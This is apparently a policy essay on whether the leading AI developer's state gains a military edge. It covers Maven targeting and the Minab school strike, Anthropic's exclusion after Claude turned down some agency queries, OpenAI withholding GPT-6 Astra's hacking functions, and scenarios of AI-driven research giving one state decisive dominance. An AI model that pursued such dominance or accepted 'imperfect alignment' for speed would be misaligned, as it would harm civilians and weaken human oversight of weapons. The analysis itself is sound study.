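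China is in a much better industrial position than Japan was. It accounts for more than a quarter of the world's manufacturing, and the United States for about a sixth. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's civilian drones. If AI makes cheap uncrewed weapons effective, China could produce them faster than anyone else. Japan lost partly because it could not replace its ships and pilots. China would be more likely to run short of chips than of drones.

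China has more to protect than interwar Germany did. The German army of the 1920s had little equipment or bureaucracy to defend, while the PLA has about two million people, the largest navy in the world by number of ships and three aircraft carriers. Its admirals and generals have careers invested in those forces, as their American counterparts do.

### Purges, party control and trust

The comparison with the Red Army of the late 1930s is less favourable to China. Like China, the Soviet Union had revisionist aims, large factories and designs copied from abroad, but Stalin's purges wrecked its early lead in mechanised units.

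Xi dismisses and imprisons many generals, usually for corruption. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, one of the few senior commanders with combat experience.

Purges can help a military if they remove people who block change, as Prussia's dismissals after 1806 did. But Scharnhorst's commission chose officers for competence, while Xi also demands loyalty. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may hesitate to report that an expensive AI system doesn't work. The corruption the purges target is also a problem, because a military that cheats on purchases can't rely on its own test results.

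The party's control also affects how officers command. In most PLA units a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a party committee makes the important decisions. The panzer divisions, by contrast, depended on officers who didn't wait for orders. Chinese military newspapers have complained for a decade about officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. They call these failings the "five incapables".

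This weakness may be part of AI's appeal for the PLA, since a program that recommends decisions could make up for poor commanders. It could also let generals in Beijing direct small units themselves. If so, the PLA would be using AI to preserve central control. That might work well in a carefully planned first strike but badly once the plan broke down.

Chinese defence experts are not confident that military AI systems would work. Bresnick reviewed dozens of their Chinese-language journal articles for a study he published in 2024. They worried that the PLA lacked good military data, that its networks and sensors might fail under attack, and that nobody could test the systems well enough to trust them. These articles are several years old, and some of the technical problems have since eased. But better language models don't produce records of real combat, and data from exercises reflects what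 the planners expected to happen. American forces have fought many more wars in recent times and can learn from them.

The PLA can learn from other countries' wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge, while AI tools tested in battle spread to other armies. Pakistan flew Chinese-built fighters against India in May 2025, which gave China's engineers some evidence of how their aircraft and missiles perform. Second-hand lessons can be valuable, and the US Marines learned a great deal from Britain's failure at Gallipoli. But such lessons are more useful for improving weapons than for training officers to make decisions under fire.

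China may also benefit from being slightly late. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) separates the race to develop advanced AI from the race to adopt it in the armed forces. He argues that a later adopter can overtake the first if it handles accidents better, because every serious failure reduces what the early adopter gains. A military six months behind could learn from the failures of American systems, but only from those that became public. To handle its own accidents better, it would also need officers willing to report them.

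## How well is the United States turning its AI lead into military use?

Private companies build the leading American AI models, so the armed forces have to buy access, agree terms with the makers and work out what the models are good for. Since late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has bought access quickly and used AI to help choose targets in a war with Iran. There is much less evidence that AI has changed how American forces fight or what they achieve.

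### When the inventor is a company

The Admiralty owned the first carriers and the War Office owned the first tanks. When Britain used them badly, the government was at fault, and ministers could in principle have fixed the problem by giving orders. An American defence secretary can order his staff to use AI, but he can't order a company to build a model the way he wants.

Private inventors developed military technology before AI, as Christie did with his tanks. Once an army had bought a tank, the seller had no say in how the army used it. An AI company, by contrast, decides how to train its model, which requests the model should refuse, and when to replace it with a newer one.

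This helps the department in one respect. Britain's tank trials depended on a small army budget, whereas AI companies raise their own money and will keep improving their models whatever Congress does. The drawback, Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, is that technology developed for profit spreads quickly, because companies sell it abroad and their competitors have good reason to copy it.

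### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to label objects in drone footage, with Google as its technology partner. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, Google left in 2018 after protests about its part in targeting, and the software company Palantir took over. The resulting Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one screen and identifies possible targets.

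The department gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the limit to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told commanders that Maven would become a "programme of record" by the end of September, a status that gives it stable long-term funding.

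Actual use is harder to measure than contracts. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps began offering Maven to all its units, including the reserves, in October 2026. About 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer, or roughly 3 per cent of the 170,000 on active duty. But the Marines have replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application, a small but real change of routine.

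Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, set out the department's current strategy in a memo signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wants an "AI-first" force that has the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Seven priority projects each have one accountable leader, who must report progress every month. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to discover new ways of fighting. A new board can waive any internal rule that the law doesn't require, and exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that AI systems may not do quite what their users intend.

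Historians of military innovation would recommend much of this. Reeves's work on Langley was also a field experiment with a protector in Washington. But the memo is a set of orders, and the best evidence that people have followed them concerns GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial AI models.

GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June, according to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports that an official put the number at over two million in a single week in September, or about two-thirds of the department's three million staff. Adoption has been very fast, but a clerk who asked one question counts the same in these figures as an officer who plans with AI every day.

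Most evidence of what users gain comes from the people who built the tools. For example, a captain who leads the department's generative AI task force said that an AI agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

Auditors have found the department weaker at the slower work of preparing people and data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in October that the office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. By April, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Its working council on responsible AI did not meet from late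 2024 until August 2025. An earlier GAO recommendation that the department set a timetable for identifying its AI workforce was still open in September 2025.

Data is also a problem. The agency that buys the military's spare parts is still trying to establish a single authoritative source for its supply data, according to officials cited in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

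### Drones that Congress has not yet paid for

The largest AI-related plans depend on money the department doesn't have. Its request for fiscal year 2027 includes $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Both sums are part of a $350 billion package that the administration hopes to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate committee's own bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

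The House has proposed a much smaller package of $60 billion, mostly for munitions and the cost of current wars. Republican losses in the November midterm elections have probably made the full sum less likely.

ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down the $53.6 billion, though it places the sum in the regular budget request. The plan would spend $16.9 billion on buying uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion on counter-drone systems and $13.5 billion on supplying forces under attack. Only $4.5 billion would go to "collaborative autonomy", which covers drones working together. Most of the money would therefore go to factories and hardware, where the United States has no lead over China.

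Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The command would have its own authority to buy and deploy drones, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

### Iran: faster targeting, no decision

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defence officials say Maven helped them identify and bomb more than 2,000 in the first four days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month.

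These totals don't show how much AI contributed, because American planners had studied Iran for decades and already had the aircraft and missiles. The time that staff saved is better evidence. Officials interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) said that drawing up a list of proposed targets used to take hours, and that Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

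On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The department has not released its investigation, so the explanation comes from unnamed officials who took part in it. An intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. One analyst had noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database.

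The site went into Maven with its old label and became a recommended target for the first day. The officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that checks old intelligence for inconsistencies.

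The head of Central Command said people made the final decisions. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that nothing published shows an AI system choosing the school by itself. Hegseth had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

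The failure resembles the problem of contradictory reports that Dowding's filter room solved before 1940. In 2026 the United States had far better sensors and software than Dowding had, and one of its analysts had spotted the changes at the site. But it had no reliable way to pass this information to the people choosing targets. Speeding up one stage also left less time to notice errors at the next.

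Maven's earlier record is mixed as well. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The strike that followed killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. Shabibi also studied Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Which strikes used Maven is still secret, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of other changes in the campaign.

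By late November the war had produced no clear result. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the software failed, because bombing alone may never have been able to achieve what the leaders wanted. The British had a similar problem after their breakthrough at Cambrai.

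### Anthropic and the right to refuse

The January strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic would not let the department use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). On 3 March, three days after the war began, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred its products from the department's contracts.

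In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the second designation, unlike the law behind the first, does not require a hostile motive. The appeals court accepted evidence of two kinds of trouble. Claude had turned down queries from researchers working for one agency, and Anthropic had complained that a possible operation would break the company's terms of use. The department argued that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths.

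Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, which is true of most AI suppliers. In mid-November Anthropic was still contesting the ruling.

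The dispute reduced the department's access to the country's best models. The department gave itself until 30 September to end all work involving Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, so the ban may take effect unevenly. Reuters had reported that Maven used Claude, so the ban also affected software the department was using in the war.

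The department has other suppliers. GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI, according to Savage Minds' commentary *Perilous Surrender*. Having several competing suppliers protects the department from any one company's refusal, a protection the Royal Navy lacked for its aircraft. But the department has cut itself off from one of the leading developers, even though it wants every leading model within 30 days.

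### GPT-6 Astra and the capabilities that companies hold back

A company can also limit access without a contract dispute. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

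Hegseth's 30-day rule doesn't cover these functions, because its 30 days start at public release and OpenAI has not released them to the public. A contract clause permitting any lawful use can remove restrictions on what a company sells, but it doesn't oblige the company to sell everything it has. Churchill decided to share the magnetron, but in September 2026 a company made the first decision about who could use a capability that any cyber command would want.

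The department still has a lot of influence, since it is a large customer and has shown that it will punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Restricted access may also help the United States against followers, because foreign developers can't train their models on answers they can't obtain and so should take longer to copy a capability.

### Does the Royal Navy comparison fit?

Horowitz's 2018 comparison with the Royal Navy now looks poor on the speed of adoption. The Royal Navy of the 1920s had little money and hardly any senior officers who wanted more aircraft. The US defense secretary threatens to cut funding for exercises that leave out AI, the department has had more than two million AI users in a week, and its main AI system has worked at full scale in a war.

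The comparison fits the department's use of AI much better. Horowitz considered Maven easy to adopt because it threatens no high-status career and leaves the services organised as they were. As examples of resistance, he cited the Air Force, whose fighter pilots were slow to invest in uncrewed aircraft, and the military's decision not to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. In Iran, Maven helped existing missiles and aircraft find their targets faster, much as British carrier aircraft were first meant to spot for battleships. Maven's success therefore doesn't show that the services would accept AI that made their favourite weapons less important.

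Some officials share this worry. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, has complained that the department historically used too little AI. He has also said that if Congress refuses to fund drones, the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying them, which would be a serious test of its intentions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "slow and incomplete" way the forces absorb lessons from recent battlefields into training and doctrine.

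Military careers are changing a little. The Army has a robotics specialty for warrant officers, but they are technical experts who seldom command large units, so it offers nothing like the route to the top that American naval aviators had between the world wars. A four-star drone command would create one very senior post.

The Autonomous Warfare Command might also repeat Britain's mistake of letting a separate service supply the navy's aircraft, because it would buy drones for the army, navy and air force without being part of any of them. If the drones don't suit the units that have to fight with them, the services may treat them as someone else's project.

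## Would the leading AI developer's state gain the military advantage?

A lead of a few months in AI models is unlikely to give the United States a lasting military advantage as long as armed forces take years to change how they fight. The same lead could matter enormously if AI also did most of the work of making those changes. Political scientists who study military innovation tend to expect change to remain slow, while some AI executives and forecasters expect it to become fast. Such rapid change depends on AI systems that nobody has built, so history can make it look more or less likely but can't rule it out.

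### Two ways military AI could spread

In 2018 it was too early to tell how quickly military AI would spread, so Horowitz described two possibilities in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. In one, the programs armed forces need are much like the ones companies sell. Google had already publicly released its machine-learning software, TensorFlow, and many researchers published their methods, so others could copy them. In that case, Horowitz expected many countries to compete, as they had over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century. No military could keep a better program than its rivals for long, so military strength would depend more on the number of weapons and the quality of organisation and training.

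In the other case, the most valuable programs have no civilian use. No company needs software that coordinates a whole battle, and such software has to keep working while an enemy hacks it or feeds it false data. A rival would have to steal it or repeat the research, so the first military to have it could stay ahead for longer. Only the great powers could compete. Horowitz thought a leader could still fall behind if it was reluctant to use what it had. If China's commanders were more willing than America's to let software manage a battle, power could shift in Asia.

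Both possibilities have partly come true. General models have spread quickly, and Chinese military researchers built a chatbot on an American model. Maven, which depends on American intelligence data and networks, would be much harder for another country to copy. Horowitz also expected a trained program to need far less computing power than it took to train. That assumption has held up poorly, because running thousands of copies of a large model takes a data centre.

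In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that, judging by history, being able to adopt a new technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. His testimony, published as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. He expected AGI to affect whether forces can hide from those hunting them, whether a few precise weapons beat many cheap ones, and whether commanders should control a battle centrally. He expected the states that adapted best to these changes to gain influence. He cites only Horowitz's 2010 book for the historical claim, so his testimony shows that the idea is influential but adds no new evidence for it.

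### What happened with electricity

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) compare AI to electricity rather than to the tank or the aircraft carrier, because electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that the whole economy uses and that improves other technologies. They argue that such a technology strengthens armed forces through many small uses and higher factory output, and that most of the benefit comes after a long delay.

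Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns, rather than for the terrible new weapons, such as destructive rays, that people in the 1880s and 1890s had expected. On dreadnoughts, electrical communications and range-finders let officers aim all the heavy guns together at long range.

The first practical dynamos date from the 1860s, but even the earliest adopters did not make the main military uses of electricity standard until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully. Senior officers resisted because they thought radio threatened their authority aboard ship.

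Armed forces also needed help from the civilian economy. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100, so the army struggled to keep its electricians. It had built its coastal forts to run on direct current, but civilian industry settled on alternating current, and the army eventually had to switch.

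Ding and Dafoe test their theory by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military tried hard to electrify by paying for research, training scientists and subsidising firms, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn about its electric mines. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of its two armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to Russian radio messages, learned the armies' marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

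Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its officers may have been more conservative, so Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines to check whether these differences explained its trouble with electricity. A submarine force needs a small number of people with fairly narrow skills. Russia did much better with submarines than with electricity. It had 18 submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. If general backwardness had been the main problem, Russia should have been about as far behind in submarines as in electricity.

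The comparison is clever, but it rests on a single case. Britain and Russia fought on the same side, so the gap between them never decided a battle. Tannenberg is better evidence because Germany had a strong electrical industry, though Russian generals made other serious mistakes there. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of using one case and note that AI differs from electricity in important ways, since some AI systems can act on their own.

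They date the present wave of AI from the early 2010s, when researchers made breakthroughs in deep learning, the method behind today's models. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Simple uses already seem to be spreading faster than that. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil website reached most defence department staff within a year, while the US Navy took fifteen years to adopt radio.

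But most of the gains may not come from simple uses. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper, suggests that people may be using AI as factory owners first used electricity. The owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work around it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told the OpenAI researchers that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared a military that can't adapt to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

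Horowitz agrees with Ding and Dafoe that adoption matters but disagrees about who benefits. He expects technology with commercial origins to narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Ding and Dafoe expect the gap to last or grow if the leading military can draw on more civilian skill. On their theory, a state's best laboratory matters less than the number of ordinary engineers who can adapt a model for a radar, a supply depot or a headquarters.

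### The argument that advanced AI is different

The opposing view is that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its supporters often speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all its rivals.

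In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case that the leading AI developer's state would gain the military advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (Situational Awareness, 2024), he wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. According to a *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later. Superintelligence would then speed up the rest of science and technology, including weapons.

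Aschenbrenner therefore thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because it might separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it. Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Once America was clearly winning, he wanted it to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in return for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence.

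Others have made similar claims since. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compared the only nation with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In September 2026 President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic gains if governments believe such claims, but that doesn't make them false.

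The crucial step is using AI to improve AI. The number of skilled researchers now limits how quickly a company can make progress. If AI systems did the research, each better system would produce its successor sooner than the one before. If research became ten times faster, the leader would make as much progress in four months as it now makes in forty. A follower only four months behind could then face a much more capable opponent.

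In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI being able to outperform people at most tasks. Nobody has experienced this situation, so the survey mainly shows that the idea isn't confined to a few enthusiasts.

Very advanced AI could change the usual relationship between inventors and exploiters by producing a weapon that needs little adoption. Mitre told the Senate that adoption usually matters more than invention, but he also warned about "wonder weapons", such as an AI so good at finding flaws in computer networks that one attack could leave an enemy unable to respond in kind. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top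 1 per cent of people. Such a weapon would need few new units and no new factories. It would be more like the atomic bomb, which the United States used within weeks of its first test, than the aircraft carrier.

AI could also speed up military science until the other side's weapons were obsolete. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster, so that by 2040 scientists have made progress that would once have taken a century. The United States is planning twelve Columbia-class missile submarines, and before the last one entered service, the technology for finding them would be far beyond what their designers had expected.

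The most important possibility for this debate is that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Dowding's experimenters needed about two years to learn how to turn radar readings into interceptions. An AI that could do most office work might draft a new doctrine, test it in thousands of simulated battles, write the training courses and redesign the headquarters in far less time. One of the main uncertainties Pruet and colleagues list is whether AI will surpass people at devising strategy. If it does, the state with the best AI might also adopt it fastest, and the delay that let others overtake Britain with tanks and carriers could largely disappear.

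### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

The political scientist James Fearon argues that the leading AI developer's state would gain the military advantage. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which a stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. A war between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Even a state with much better drones would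 have to compete this way against another nuclear power.

To avoid devastating nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or stop nearly all of those launched in reply. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. The defender could deploy decoys, move its launchers at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal.

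A near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to build. It would have to stop missiles that change course unpredictably, and it would do nothing against a bomb that agents had smuggled into a city. Fearon admits that an AI able to control people's minds could defeat all these measures. But he argues that if we assume AI could have any power we can imagine, we can no longer have a useful discussion about policy.

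This is a strong argument against the idea that the first country to reach AGI could simply disarm its rivals. It is less reassuring about how long a defender might need to respond. Disconnecting a computer network can be quick, but building new launchers or moving submarines takes years. If AI greatly improved submarine detection, a nuclear power that had not prepared could be exposed for a while. But the attacker would have to build sensors and weapons, so slow production would also protect the defender. Aschenbrenner's interceptors would take time to build too, so his scenario needs an explosion in manufacturing as well as in intelligence.

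Fearon also thinks a smaller advantage is quite possible. He expects the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield to be able to seize or hold territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital, much as Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The most worrying case is Taiwan. American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to missiles, and better targeting could help China disable them early in an attack.

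He guesses that AI would favour the defender once both sides had it. An attacker has to cross open ground, where better sensors would find it and more accurate weapons would hit it. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be at least as exposed, so Taiwan's defenders might gain more from AI than China would.

Leaders may still act on the belief that a rival is about to win. Karl Mueller points out in another chapter of the collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Rendall and colleagues add that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

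### Could anyone get far enough ahead?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the leader could get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. They picture AI progress as a series of levels. Supporters of a race seem to assume that AI at some level will let its owner dominate a rival only one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that domination would take a gap of many levels, such as level 30 against level 15.

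They give several reasons why so large a gap would be hard to create:

- **Diminishing returns.** Each improvement at the frontier may take more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can catch up cheaply by training on the leader's outputs.
- **Theft.** On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally at level two or three. Only the fifth level would protect them against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.
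- **Sabotage.** A state that expected to be dominated would have strong reasons to attack the leader's data centres, with malware or with missiles.
- **Slow manufacturing.** Military strength depends heavily on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software.

If AI systems were doing the research, stealing a model would help a rival less than it seems, because the rival's research capacity would depend on how many copies it could run. The United States has far more computing power than China, so China could run far fewer copies of the same model. The theft could still let China catch up for a time, but the United States would probably pull ahead again.

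Sabotage could preserve a balance only by risking war, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give as one of their reasons for avoiding a race. Their point about manufacturing relies partly on Ding and Dafoe, so it isn't an independent argument. They also concede that AI might discover much more efficient ways of training AI, which could still let a leader pull far ahead.

Horowitz took a similar view in his 2018 article, though it was not about AGI. He wrote that being first to AGI would matter in itself only if it locked in a country's lead, and he thought it unlikely that one country would get that far ahead before others caught up.

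Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those later cycles have barely begun, but late in 2026 several Chinese companies are still only months behind the leaders, so the early evidence is against the prediction.

### A four-month lead and a five-year delay

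A hypothetical calculation shows when a lead in models would start to matter. Suppose the leader has a new model four months before the follower, which is near the low end of current estimates of the American lead over China. Suppose also that one military is a fifth faster than the other at turning a new model into a capability it can fight with. I made up the adoption times to show how the parts fit together.

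If the slower military needs 60 months to adopt the model, the faster one needs 48. The follower gets the model in month 4. If the follower is faster, it is ready in month 52, eight months before the leader. If the leader is faster, it is ready in month 48, sixteen months before the follower. The table repeats the calculation for shorter adoption times.

| Slower military's adoption time | If the follower adopts a fifth faster | If the leader adopts a fifth faster |
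|---|---|---|
| 60 months | Follower ahead by 8 months | Leader ahead by 16 months |
| 20 months | Both ready together | Leader ahead by 8 months |
| 12 months | Leader ahead by 1.6 months | Leader ahead by 6.4 months |
| 6 months | Leader ahead by 2.8 months | Leader ahead by 5.2 months |
| 3 months | Leader ahead by 3.4 months | Leader ahead by 4.6 months |

With a five-year delay, the result depends mostly on who adopts faster. When adoption takes only a few months, the leader is ahead in both columns, by close to the four months it started with. If *L* is the lead in models, *A* the slower military's adoption time and *d* the fraction of that time the follower saves, the leader is ready first when

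*A* < *L* / *d*

Here the threshold is 4 / 0.2, or 20 months, but it is sensitive to the inputs. If the follower needed only half as long as the leader, the leader would be ready first only if its adoption took less than 8 months. If the leader had a twelve-month lead in models and the follower was a fifth faster, the threshold would be 60 months.

AI might not shorten every part of adoption. Suppose that 36 of the 60 months go on planning, training and reorganisation, and 24 on building and delivering equipment. If AI cut the first part to 3 months but did not shorten the second, the total would be 27 months, still above the threshold. A follower that was a fifth faster would be ready about six weeks before the leader. An attack on computer networks needs hardly any new equipment, so its adoption time might fall to three months. The leader would then be ahead by more than three months in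 either column. A lead in models should therefore matter first in work that is mostly software, such as hacking and intelligence analysis.

A three-month lead is useful only to a state that is ready to act within three months, as Germany was in 1940. The calculation also leaves out how much better the leader's model is. If AI research sped up tenfold, a three-month lead would be worth thirty months of progress at today's rate, and a state might be much more tempted to use it.

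### Where the two sides disagree

AI is improving quickly and is starting to help with its own development. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Amadori and colleagues (2025) cited its estimate that this length doubles every seven months. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings.

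These figures are consistent with both the early stages of an AI that improves itself and a useful tool that still depends on people. If runaway progress had begun, the leaders should be pulling further ahead of their followers. The American lead over China has shown no lasting trend since 2023, and tighter chip controls could also explain any widening in late 2026.

**Ease of copying.** Followers have so far matched each publicly sold model within months, which supports the sceptics. But if companies keep the most useful military capabilities private, as OpenAI has done with GPT-6 Astra's full hacking functions, followers will have to steal them or develop them independently. It is hard to tell from public sources how often theft succeeds, because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to disclose it.

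The US military's best-known successes with AI have needed little reorganisation. Maven, for example, sped up targeting for aircraft and missiles that the services already had. Large forces of cheap, AI-coordinated drones would require much more reorganisation, but they are still mostly plans.

No one has yet shown that AI speeds up reform. Fearon doubts that even AGI could do so easily, because people in an organisation have conflicting interests. An AI could write an excellent plan for replacing half the fighter squadrons with drones, but it couldn't make the pilots support the change. A leader who trusted the AI could impose the plan, much as Congress imposed reform by reserving carrier commands for aviators. All this evidence comes from AI well short of AGI, so it counts against fast adoption today, but we can infer little from it about what AGI could do.

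The sceptics' case is strongest on physical production. A better model can help design a drone, but someone still has to build it, and China is well ahead at that. Those who expect rapid change answer that AI will eventually run the factories too. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks the greatest military benefit of AGI may go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, but he expects that to depend more on how well a country is governed than on whether it has the best AI.

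Computer networks are the main exception, because an attack on them needs no factory. Fearon says that a state able to find every intruder in its own systems and disable its enemy's command networks could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a time. He doesn't know whether that is realistic. If both sides could break into each other's networks equally well, he thinks they might become slightly less likely to fight, because neither could be sure its own weapons would work.
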